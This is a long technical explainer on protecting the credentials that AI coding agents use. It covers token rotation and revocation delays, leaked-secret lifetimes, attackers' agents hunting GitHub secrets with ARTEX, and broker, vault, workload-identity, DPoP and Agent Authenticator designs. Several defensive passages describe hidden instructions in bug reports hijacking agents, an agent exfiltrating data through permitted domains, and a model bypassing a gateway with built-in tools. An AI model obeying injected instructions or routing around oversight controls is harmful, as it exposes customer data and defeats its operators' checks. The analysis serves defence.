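If the thief used B just before step 4, they could still have a working access token for up to another hour. With one-hour tokens, the exposure window is therefore about two hours at most, down from 74. If the agent refreshes first, the thief's token is outdated, and using it sets off the same alarm.

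Rotation without reuse detection could make things worse for the developer. If the server rejected A in step 3 but left B valid, the developer would have to log in again while the thief kept a working token. A service that follows the Model Context Protocol's rotation rule may still lack reuse detection, so a company should ask its supplier what happens when someone presents an old token.

Reuse detection works only if both the thief and the agent use the token. If the developer goes on leave for two weeks and the laptop stays shut, the agent never presents A, and the thief can keep exchanging tokens. Reuse detection can also raise false alarms. If the connection drops before the agent receives its new refresh token, the agent may try the old one again and lose its access. The overnight triage agent's job could then fail without anyone noticing until morning.

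The stated lifetime of a refresh token can be misleading too. OAuth 2.0 has no rule on when refresh tokens expire (Watson, 2026, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*). Some servers end the user's authorization after a fixed period. Some also set an idle limit, which cancels a refresh token that the client hasn't used for a certain time.

In Watson's example, the authorization lasts ten days and the client must exchange its refresh token at least every seven. A client that waits until day 8 can no longer exchange it, while one that does so on day 7 has three days of access left.

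An idle limit stops a thief who finds the token in an old collection of stolen data, but not one who uses it regularly, because each exchange restarts the idle period. If the 90 days in the worked example were only an idle limit, such a thief could keep access until someone revoked it. Watson's draft would have authorization servers report both limits to clients. Until services adopt something like it, administrators have to look for the limits in each service's documentation.

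Changing the developer's password may not end the agent's access, because the IETF's guidance allows a server to cancel refresh tokens after a password change or logout but doesn't require it.

### Does removing an employee end access at once?

With enterprise-managed authorization, an administrator can use Okta to remove a developer's access to the tracker. Sources disagree about how soon that access ends. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide to the extension, revocation takes effect "immediately across all MCP clients". Anthropic's launch announcement promises only that a removed employee's access "expires fast instead of lingering on an old token".

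The guide is right about new tokens, because Okta checks its policy whenever an agent requests a new signed assertion (ID-JAG). If the agent uses a refresh token for that request, Parecki and colleagues require the identity provider to check that the refresh token hasn't been revoked.

But the agent may already have an access token from the tracker's authorization server. In Parecki and colleagues' sample replies, that token lasts 24 hours (86,400 seconds), and the ID-JAG, the assertion the agent exchanges for it, lasts five minutes. An agent could therefore obtain the assertion just before the administrator removed the developer, exchange it almost five minutes later, and keep its access for about 24 hours and 5 minutes after the removal.

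WorkOS's *Inside the ID-JAG* (2026) notes that the draft sets no maximum lifetime for an ID-JAG, and that the dates in its sample assertions give a lifetime of about 17 minutes.

In *Your IdP authorized the connection, not the action*, Babu says access tokens in this flow typically last around 24 hours. Babu gives no survey to support that, and the post promotes a SecureAuth product that checks each action an agent takes. But Babu correctly explains that removing the user stops new exchanges immediately, while an existing token works until it expires or the service checks it.

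Anthropic suggests shorter-lived access tokens as the solution. But the tracker's authorization server sets the lifetime, so the company's administrator can shorten it only if the tracker offers that option.

Introspection alone isn't enough, because the tracker's MCP server would check the token with the tracker's authorization server, which might have no record that Okta had removed the developer. Okta would also have to send a revocation signal, a message that lets the tracker cancel the developer's existing tokens. A SCIM request to delete the developer's tracker account could also work, if the tracker cancelled the account's tokens when it deleted the account.

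The table uses a five-minute ID-JAG and shows how these choices affect the delay.

| Arrangement at the tracker | Longest access after removal at Okta |
|---|---|
| 24-hour tokens, no introspection or signal | 24 hours and 5 minutes |
| 15-minute tokens, no introspection or signal | 20 minutes |
| 24-hour tokens with introspection, but no signal | 24 hours and 5 minutes |
| 24-hour tokens with introspection on every request and a signal | Until the tracker processes the signal |

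Only the last arrangement can stop a token the agent already has almost as quickly as the guide's "immediately" suggests. Anthropic's description is more accurate for the other arrangements, provided their tokens are short-lived. The guide doesn't explain how an existing token would stop working, so an administrator should test this before relying on it, for example by removing a test user while an agent is making regular requests and timing how long the tracker keeps accepting them.

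If a company dismisses someone it doesn't trust, it should also cancel that person's sessions and tokens at the tracker and change any shared passwords the person knew.

### Replacing a personal access token

A personal access token is usually simpler to replace than a shared key because one developer created it and probably remembers where they used it. The developer can create a second token, paste it into the agent's configuration, check that the agent works and delete the first. A personal script that uses the old token will fail unless the developer updates it too.

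Revoking a token is difficult when the developer who owns it is away or doesn't respond. An administrator may be able to block the token from accessing the company's data, but on some services only the owner can revoke it completely. The developer may also have copied it into a build system, where colleagues depend on it without knowing whose it is.

### Replacing a shared key

A post by Okta, which sells an alternative to static keys, gives the familiar example of a team that has copied one API token into three services, a build pipeline and a local `.env` file. To rotate the token, the team has to create a new one, search every repository for the old one and redeploy all three services. It may still miss a small scheduled job on an old server. The post's author has seen production keys go years without rotation because the developer who created them had left and nobody wanted to cause a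 failure.

*Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (GitGuardian, The Hacker News, 2026) explains why rotating or revoking leaked credentials often stalls. A security engineer may know that a key has leaked but not which services depend on it. The developers who do know are busy, and the alert they receive may give only a file path and the type of secret. One team manages identities, another runs the vault and a third checks the code, so nobody has all the information.

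GitGuardian recommends revoking the old key last:

1. Issue a replacement and store it in a vault.
2. Change every program so that it fetches the key from the vault.
3. Deploy the changes and watch for failures.
4. Revoke the old key and confirm that the service refuses it.

This order works well for routine rotation, and it makes the next rotation easier because the programs no longer contain their own copies of the key. But it requires the service to accept both the old and new keys for a while. If a database allows only one password per account, the administrator can create a second account with the same permissions, move the programs to it and then disable the first.

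GitGuardian's rule, "Revoke last, never first", goes too far for a key that a thief is already using. In the worked example, it would give the thief another 48 hours of access while the team updated eight files. If the key opens customer records and the programs that need it only produce weekly reports, the company should revoke it immediately and accept the failures. The decision is harder if revocation would stop customers from paying. Narrowing the key's permissions or blocking the thief's network address might reduce the damage while the team works.

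Changing a database password may not end the thief's access. Databases commonly check a password only at login, so the thief could keep using a connection that was already open. The administrator should close existing connections after changing the password.

### How long leaked secrets keep working

GitGuardian has retested secrets that it confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. An owner who hasn't cancelled a leaked key within the first few years seems unlikely to cancel it in the next year.

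The retest is good evidence that many leaked secrets stay valid for years, but it can't show why. The Hacker News article says that teams hesitate to revoke secrets because they don't know what will break. That probably explains some cases, but other owners may not know about the leak, may have abandoned the project, or may have chosen to keep a key because it gives access to nothing valuable.

Most of these leaks also predate MCP, which appeared in late 2024, so the 64% doesn't measure agents' credentials. It is still relevant because agents use many of the same API keys and database passwords. A new key with no expiry date and no clear owner has the same weaknesses in an MCP configuration file.

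Even companies with large security teams may fail to finish rotating credentials, though this can be hard to prove afterwards. In mid-May 2026, an attacker used secrets stolen from Microsoft's GitHub build system to publish malicious Python packages, and another attack followed in early June. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* reports that Microsoft apparently never rotated the secrets used in the first attack.

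StepSecurity lists incomplete rotation as one of three possible explanations. The other two are that the malware infected the same contributor again and stole new tokens, and that the attacker used a different contributor's token and disguised the source. TechRadar's explanation is plausible, but StepSecurity's list better reflects the uncertainty.

After the June attack, GitHub's automated abuse detection disabled 73 repositories in 105 seconds. The shutdown came hours after the malicious commit, so shortening those 105 seconds would have made almost no difference. Disabling a repository also doesn't revoke a token stolen through it.

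### How quickly attackers use leaked secrets

AI agents can now search for leaked credentials and try them without waiting for a person. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* (2026) describes attacks with ARTEX, an open-source framework in which language models run security-testing tools. GitGuardian sponsored the article, a GitGuardian employee wrote it, and the company benefits if readers believe manual revocation is too slow.

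In the article's main example, which comes from a Microsoft investigation, an agent searched public GitHub repositories, found an application's secret and used it to sign in to a company's Microsoft cloud account. Five minutes after starting the search, the agent began copying data from the company's key vault. Some of its requests had failed because they used the wrong version of the vault's interface, but the agent corrected the version and succeeded about 28 seconds later without human help.

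Independent reports support this account of the attack. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) reports that attackers used ARTEX to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets and that their agents then acted inside the affected organisations. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, adds that from 28 October Microsoft saw sign-ins with leaked credentials from a single network address. Later in November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) named six groups, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, that had used the framework to speed up their existing methods.

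The sponsored article also cites an FBI alert reporting that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. This is not directly comparable to the five-minute figure, which measures the time from the start of a search to the first theft of data.

Neither figure shows how long a secret was public before an attacker found it. GitGuardian writes that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed, but a five-minute search could have found a key published in 2022. To support the claim, researchers would need to publish test credentials at known times, record the first attempts to use them, and compare the delays with those from earlier years.

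The article's title also claims that agents find secrets "faster than teams can revoke them". This is easier to accept because revocation is often slow. Most of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack stayed valid long enough for a person searching by hand to use them. Agents make the problem worse mainly by letting attackers check many more leaks with little extra effort.

If an attack takes five minutes, automatic revocation would help only if it started within that time. But a company that has the key in eight files could rarely risk revoking it automatically without knowing what would fail.

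## Ways to keep reusable secrets out of the agent's reach

An agent can't print, save or leak a password that it can't read. Several designs try to keep passwords and other reusable secrets away from agents, but each one solves only some of the problems behind the thefts. Ganesan's November 2026 paper, *Agent Authenticator*, offers a way to compare them. It examines five incidents, including the Nx and Shai-Hulud attacks, and finds four failure classes:

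- **Secrets that anything nearby can read.** The agent, the programs it starts and other code on the machine can copy a credential, and a thief can use the copy from anywhere.
- **Safeguards inside the agent.** Text or settings that take over the agent can also disable the checks meant to restrain it.
- **Excessive scope.** A credential permits more than the task needs and outlasts the task.
- **Missing attribution.** The service can't tell the agent's actions from the developer's, and nothing links an action to the person who authorized it.

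Ganesan picked incidents that showed different kinds of failure, so the list doesn't show how common each kind is. It still works well as a checklist, and the running example can fail on every point. The database password is in a plain file, the rule against reading `.env` relies on the agent to enforce it, the shared account can change every table, and the database log shows only `invoice_app`.

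### Fetching the password from a vault at launch

The smallest change is to take the password out of the configuration file. Skverer published a free tool for this, the MCP Secret Wrapper, along with the study of MCP servers. It works with AWS Secrets Manager, Amazon's vault service. The developer changes the configuration so that the agent starts the wrapper instead of the database server:

1. The agent starts the wrapper, whose configuration names an entry in the vault.
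2. The wrapper logs in to the vault and fetches the database password.
3. The wrapper starts the database server with the password in its environment.
4. The server reads the variable and logs in to the database as before.

The developer can now share the configuration file safely, and new backups of it contain no password. The company can rotate the password in one place, although a running server will keep the old value until someone restarts it.

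The password is in the server's environment from step 3 onwards, and malware running under the developer's account can usually read it there. Skverer's claim that the wrapper "ensures no exposed secrets exist on any machine hosting MCP servers" therefore goes too far. The wrapper also needs a login for the vault, and the ChainDrop worm stole logins of that kind.

The wrapper only partly fixes the problem of readable secrets. Skverer acknowledges that it doesn't reduce what a secret gives access to or how long it lasts. The vault may record that someone fetched the password, but the database log still shows only `invoice_app`.

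### Attaching the credential outside the agent

A credential broker holds a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf, so the agent never needs a copy. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a broker for coding agents on laptops. The agent runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files and network rules, and its web requests pass through a proxy outside the sandbox. Suppose the developer has a personal access token for the tracker's web interface for programs:

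1. The developer stores the token in the laptop's keychain and names the domain that may receive it, here `api.tracker.example`.
2. The developer sets `TRACKER_TOKEN` inside the sandbox to a placeholder that Docker generates, such as `sbx-cs-4f9a`.
3. The agent puts the placeholder in a header and sends the request over HTTPS.
4. The proxy checks the domain, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

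Malware that copied every variable in the sandbox would get a placeholder that is useless outside it. A hijacked agent also can't switch the proxy off, because the proxy runs outside the sandbox.

The protection has gaps. If the developer installs an infected package on the laptop itself, the malware runs on the same machine as the credential store. On a Linux machine without a keychain, Docker keeps the secrets in a file that any program under the developer's account can read. The tracker could also repeat the token in an error message. Docker searches responses for secrets of this type and masks them, but warns that it can't catch every form.

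The database password is harder to protect because Docker's proxy replaces placeholders only in the headers of HTTPS requests. A program normally logs in to a PostgreSQL database through the database's own protocol, so the proxy can't insert the real password. The developer could instead run the database's MCP server outside the sandbox. The server would hold the password, and the agent would only send it queries.

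Unattended jobs need preparation too. When a third-party add-on requests a credential, Docker prompts the developer to approve the domains that may receive it. If the overnight triage agent starts before anyone has approved them, the sandbox runs without the credential.

Google's broker, the auth manager, serves agents that run on Google's cloud. Suppose the company moves the triage agent there and the tracker is Jira, which the auth manager supports. Google Cloud's *Agent Identity auth manager overview* describes these steps:

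1. The developer approves access once, and the auth manager stores the resulting OAuth token.
2. When the agent calls the tracker, Google's agent software intercepts the call and requests the token from the auth manager.
3. The auth manager returns the token to the agent.
4. The agent's software attaches the token and sends the request to the tracker.

The model doesn't need to see the token, but step 3 puts it in the agent's process, so malicious code running there could read it. In this form, the auth manager is more like a well-managed vault than like Docker's proxy.

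Google Cloud's *Agent Identity overview* describes a stronger arrangement for companies that also use its Agent Gateway and Gemini Enterprise products. The auth manager encrypts users' credentials and the gateway decrypts them, so the agent never has them in usable form. Storing credentials in Google's vault does not provide this protection by itself.

Google does better on attribution because its logs name both the agent and the user when an agent acts for a user. But its auth manager can request only one scope at a time from GitHub or Microsoft. Google's *Agent Identity Auth Manager for ADK* still labels the feature a preview release.

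Other companies have built similar brokers. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced one for hosted sandboxes in April. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that runs a separate container beside each agent to attach the agent's keys to its requests. The container also limits where requests can go, how large they can be and how often the agent can send them.

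### An agent can misuse a secret it can't read

If the agent obeys the hidden instruction in the bug report, it can post customer records in a public comment without reading the tracker token, because the broker attaches the token to the request.

The main objection to brokers is that they stop generated code from copying secrets but not from making unexpected calls with them while it runs. Their makers accept this. In *Security boundaries in agentic architectures*, Ubl and Arora (2026) acknowledge this limit in the proxy they recommend, which their employer, Vercel, sells. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* gives a similar warning about services that a sandboxed agent may reach.

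An agent can still misuse a secret that is restricted to one domain. *Aegis OS* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose GitHub token works only at `api.github.com`. The agent could still publish private code there as a gist, GitHub's format for sharing snippets. Docker's built-in GitHub setting sends the token to the same address, so a hijacked agent in a Docker sandbox could probably do the same if the token's permissions allowed it.

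*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that restricts the type of request, the path and the structure of the data, as well as the domain. For remote logins, it allows only approved commands. A company could use these rules to let the agent comment on issues but not delete them. The broker would still let through a comment full of customer records, because such a comment has the same structure as a useful one.

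Even if misuse is still possible with a broker, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* rejects relying on narrow scopes instead for the company's own hosted agents. It argues that a narrow scope relies on an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and that this assumption gets weaker as models improve. Anthropic therefore keeps OAuth tokens in a vault outside the sandbox, and a proxy uses them to call MCP servers.

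That is a good argument for using a broker, but the token still needs narrow scopes because Anthropic's proxy will carry out a harmful request that the token permits. The customer also has to restrict the sandbox's network access. Pluto Security's *Securing Claude Managed Agents* calls the vault the service's strongest security property but found that the sandbox can reach the whole internet by default. A hijacked agent could therefore send customer records to an attacker without using any stored credential.

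Even so, a broker makes misuse easier to contain. The attacker has to work through the agent while it is running, and the company can log the requests and block them. After the Nx attack, by contrast, thieves could use copied GitHub tokens from their own computers for days.

Some actions also need human approval. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for payments, deletions, bulk exports, publication outside the company and changes to production systems. Under that rule, someone would see the public comment before it appeared, but they might miss the customer records if they didn't read the request carefully.

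### What tests of brokers have measured

Three papers report tests. Jin and colleagues compared their broker with two set-ups in which the agent held the secret. Kenney and colleagues tested a vault sold by their employer, Corvic AI. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested a gateway on a separate machine that checks each call against a company's rules and adds any credential only after approving the call.

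| Test | Without the broker | With the broker | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues: prompts ask for an API key | The key leaked in every trial | The key never leaked | 0.15 ms per web request |
| Jin and colleagues: prompts ask for misuse of a credential | No attempt succeeded | No attempt succeeded | Not reported separately |
| Kenney and colleagues: 16 checks for exposed credentials and correct use | No comparison | All 16 passed | Not measured |
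| Kodathala: eight attacks on 15 models | Fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% | No attack succeeded | At most 0.03 ms per decision |

The delays are too small to matter. Jin and colleagues measured a delay of 0.15 milliseconds against a server on the same machine, and a request across the internet normally takes far longer. Kodathala's figure covers only the decision, so a gateway elsewhere on the network would add travel time. When Anthropic moved the agent's control software out of the sandbox, the median wait for a first response fell by about 60%, because sessions no longer waited for a sandbox to start.

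Jin and colleagues used fixed prompts and scripted drivers, so the 100% leak rate shows that the key was accessible, but a real model might reveal it less often. Their misuse test can't show that the broker helps, because nobody managed to misuse a credential under any set-up.

Kenney and colleagues looked for the credential in the sandbox's variables, files and request headers. They also sent requests to three echo services, which return whatever they receive, and found no credential in the replies. A real request to GitHub worked. A connector for an economic data service kept its key secret but failed, because the vault put the key in a header and the service expected it in the web address.

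They also used their own judgment to score eight threats before and after adding the vault. With the vault, excessive permissions scored highest (15, down from 20), followed by hidden instructions (12, down from 25). They conclude that a vault is "necessary rather than sufficient", which is more credible because their employer sells one.

Kodathala tested the gateway on the banking part of AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for hidden-instruction attacks. The gateway blocked all seven calls that attackers tried to trigger, but also one legitimate payment to a new recipient. In the same test, a defence that marks untrusted text for the model let two attacks through.

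The gateway protects best against impersonation. It requires a fresh signature on every user message, so text in a bug report falsely attributed to the finance director gains no authority. If an instruction hidden in the report is for an action the developer is allowed to take, only the limits on the developer's own account apply.

Kodathala also found that when two agent programs kept their built-in shell, file and web tools, the model used those for the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway. To prevent this, a company has to disable the overlapping tools or block their network access. Such restrictions have a drawback on laptops, where Ubl and Arora report that few developers use sandboxes because they can cause compatibility problems.

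### The broker as a single point of failure

A thief who breaks into a broker may get every secret it holds. Kodathala accepts that a compromised gateway defeats the whole design, and Jin and colleagues call their broker a high-value target. Kenney and colleagues cite Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which disclosed in June 2024 that someone had accessed customers' stored secrets without authorization. The later thefts from Context.ai and Vercel similarly exposed many customers' credentials.

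The risk depends largely on who runs the broker. Docker's broker holds one developer's secrets on that developer's laptop, so breaking into it exposes about as much as reading the files it replaces. A company-wide broker is more useful to an attacker, and a vendor's broker can hold the secrets of many companies. Jin and colleagues suggest running the sensitive parts in hardware that isolates them from the operating system, but their prototype doesn't do this.

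A broker can also go down without an attack, and every agent that depends on it then loses access. CapSeal refuses requests when its external rule checker doesn't respond. This is safer than allowing them, but it would stop the invoice investigation until someone fixed the fault.

For a company with passwords scattered across 200 laptops, a central broker is probably still an improvement. Security staff can watch one system more closely than 200, and after a theft they have a list of what to replace. They lose much of that advantage if the broker holds permanent, powerful keys, because a thief who breaks into it gets them all at once. Before moving credentials to the broker, the company should therefore limit what each one permits and how long it lasts.

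### Letting a cloud platform vouch for the agent

Workload identity federation removes the stored key altogether. When a program runs on a cloud platform, the platform knows which program it started and can sign a statement saying so. A service that trusts the platform accepts the statement in place of a password. For the overnight triage agent, it would work like this:

1. An administrator configures the tracker to trust the cloud platform and to give this particular agent permission to read and label issues.
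2. The platform starts the agent and gives it a signed statement of its identity, which soon expires.
3. The agent presents the statement to the tracker's authorization server.
4. The server checks the platform's signature and issues a short-lived access token.

The developer has no key to paste, and a thief who searches old files or backups finds no credential that still works. But malware inside the running agent can still request tokens, as the attack on TanStack's release process showed.

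Google's version gives each agent its own identity and a certificate that lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. Administrators grant permissions to that identity, so they can limit one agent without affecting others. Deleting an agent leaves its permissions behind as inactive entries, which administrators have to remove. A replacement agent gets a new identity and needs new permissions, even if it has the same name and code.

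This works directly only with Google's own cloud services. To reach an outside tracker, the agent still needs an OAuth token or API key from the auth manager. An IETF draft (2026) proposes a Workload Authorization Grant to address this limitation. An agent platform would sign a statement about a running agent, and outside services could grant access in exchange for it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a matching proposal for workload identity, SEP-1933. Its *2026 MCP Roadmap* listed the proposal as under review in an area the maintainers weren't actively working on. Agent identity became a priority in August, as announced in *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026).

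Ganesan writes that workload identity fits developer laptops poorly. In the cloud, the platform starts the program and controls the machine, so it can confirm what is running. On a laptop, the developer starts the agent, and most desktop operating systems can't prove to an outside service which program made a request. The laptop could identify itself with a stored key, but malware might steal or use that key, which is the problem workload identity is meant to avoid.

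The design also has no step for human approval. A request identifies the triage agent to the tracker, but not necessarily the employee who wanted it.

### Binding tokens to a key

DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, is a standard way to tie an OAuth token to a private key that the client holds. Fett (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession at the Application Layer (DPoP)*, describes it as a way to detect stolen access and refresh tokens when someone tries to reuse them. For the coding agent and the tracker, it has four steps:

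1. The agent's client creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. When the client collects its access token, it signs a short message with the private key. The authorization server ties the token to the public key.
3. For every request to the tracker, the client signs a new message, called a proof, and sends it with the token.
4. The tracker's MCP server checks the signature and confirms that the token belongs to that key.

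The contents of a proof look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "jti": "c81f0e5a7b",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1785250800,
  "ath": "kX4vQ2n9..."
}
```

Each proof contains a unique identifier, the request method, the address, the time and a hash of the token. Someone who copied the token from a log couldn't use it, because they couldn't sign a new proof. An old proof would fail at another address and would soon expire.

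The protection depends on where the client keeps the private key. If the key is in a file next to the token, malware can copy both. A security chip can prevent malware from copying the key, but the malware may still be able to request signatures while it runs on the laptop.

DPoP also doesn't limit a token's scope or protect against hidden instructions. The proof doesn't cover the contents of the request, and in MCP every tool call goes to the same address, so a proof for reading an issue looks the same as one for deleting it. DPoP works only with OAuth tokens, so it doesn't protect API keys or database passwords.

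Google already uses DPoP for agents that connect through its gateway. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) still have to finalise their specification for it. If they miss the mid-January deadline for the March 2027 release, DPoP may have to wait for the September release. Once the specification is released, clients and servers will still have to add support.

### The Agent Authenticator

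Ganesan argues that no existing mechanism fixes all four failures and proposes the Agent Authenticator to do so. It borrows from passkeys, which let people sign in to websites with a key that stays on their device. A passkey normally needs a person to touch a sensor or enter a PIN each time, so an agent can't use one by itself. In Ganesan's design, the agent gets its own keys and a person sets the limits.

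The authenticator is a small program that runs separately from the agent and keeps its keys in the laptop's security chip. In the running example, the developer would first register the agent with the tracker:

1. The authenticator creates a key that works only with the tracker, along with evidence that the key is in secure hardware.
2. The developer sees a plain-language list of limits, called a mandate. It might let the agent read issues and add comments for 30 days, but require approval for deletions.
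3. The developer signs the mandate with a passkey. The tracker stores it with the agent's public key, which the developer can revoke separately from other credentials.

The agent could then take permitted actions without interrupting the developer. For each one, the authenticator would check the mandate and sign a statement of the requested action. The tracker would check that statement and issue a short-lived, key-bound token. If the agent tried to delete an issue, the authenticator would send a description to the developer's phone for approval, which would cover only that deletion.

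The model can't choose which service a signature is for, because the software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the network connection, much as a browser does with passkeys. If a hidden instruction sent the agent to a fake tracker, the authenticator would have no key for that address.

The authenticator would also record each action it signed or refused, with the agent's identity and the name of the person whose mandate applied. Each record would include a hash of the one before it, so nobody could remove an entry without leaving a gap. An agent could pass work to another agent only with the same limits or narrower ones.

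The design has not been fully built or tested. Ganesan reports no measurements of speed, cost or ease of use, and the security analysis is informal. Ganesan predicts from published accounts of the attacks that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents in the paper, including Nx and Shai-Hulud, and contained the other two.

The prediction for Nx is optimistic because it depends on the laptop having no credentials on disk for malware to take. That would be true only if every service the developer used had adopted the design or a broker held its credentials. Ganesan allows a broker for older services, and the database password would have to be handled that way. Malware could still take any token forgotten in a configuration file.

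Other weaknesses would remain after wide adoption. The authenticator has to identify the program requesting a signature, and on most laptops it can do so only with software checks that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat. People may also approve requests without reading them. Ganesan limits approvals to the actions listed in the mandate and says that only user studies can show whether people check requests carefully.

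### How the designs compare

These designs can be combined, as in Google's gateway, which uses a broker, platform-issued identities and key-bound tokens. The table treats each design separately, and its last row describes what Ganesan intends.

| Design | Readable secrets | Safeguards inside the agent | Excessive scope | Missing attribution | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vault wrapper** | Removes the secret from the file but puts it in the server's environment | No change | No change | The vault may log the fetch, but not each use | Available since October 2025 |
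| **Credential broker** | Keeps the secret from the agent if the broker attaches it outside the agent's process | Moves checks outside, if the agent has no other route | Helps only if the broker also restricts requests | Can log the agent, and sometimes the user | Available, though Google's is a preview |
| **Workload identity federation** | Needs no stored key, but malware can request or copy temporary tokens | The service sets the limits | Shortens access; permissions can still be too broad | Names the program, but not always the person | In use within cloud platforms; unfinished in MCP |
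| **Key-bound tokens (DPoP)** | Make a copied token useless without its key | No change | No change | No change | In use at Google; unfinished in MCP |
| **Agent Authenticator** | Keeps keys in secure hardware | Checks limits in a separate program | A person signs limits and approves risky actions | Links each action to an agent and a person | A design on paper |
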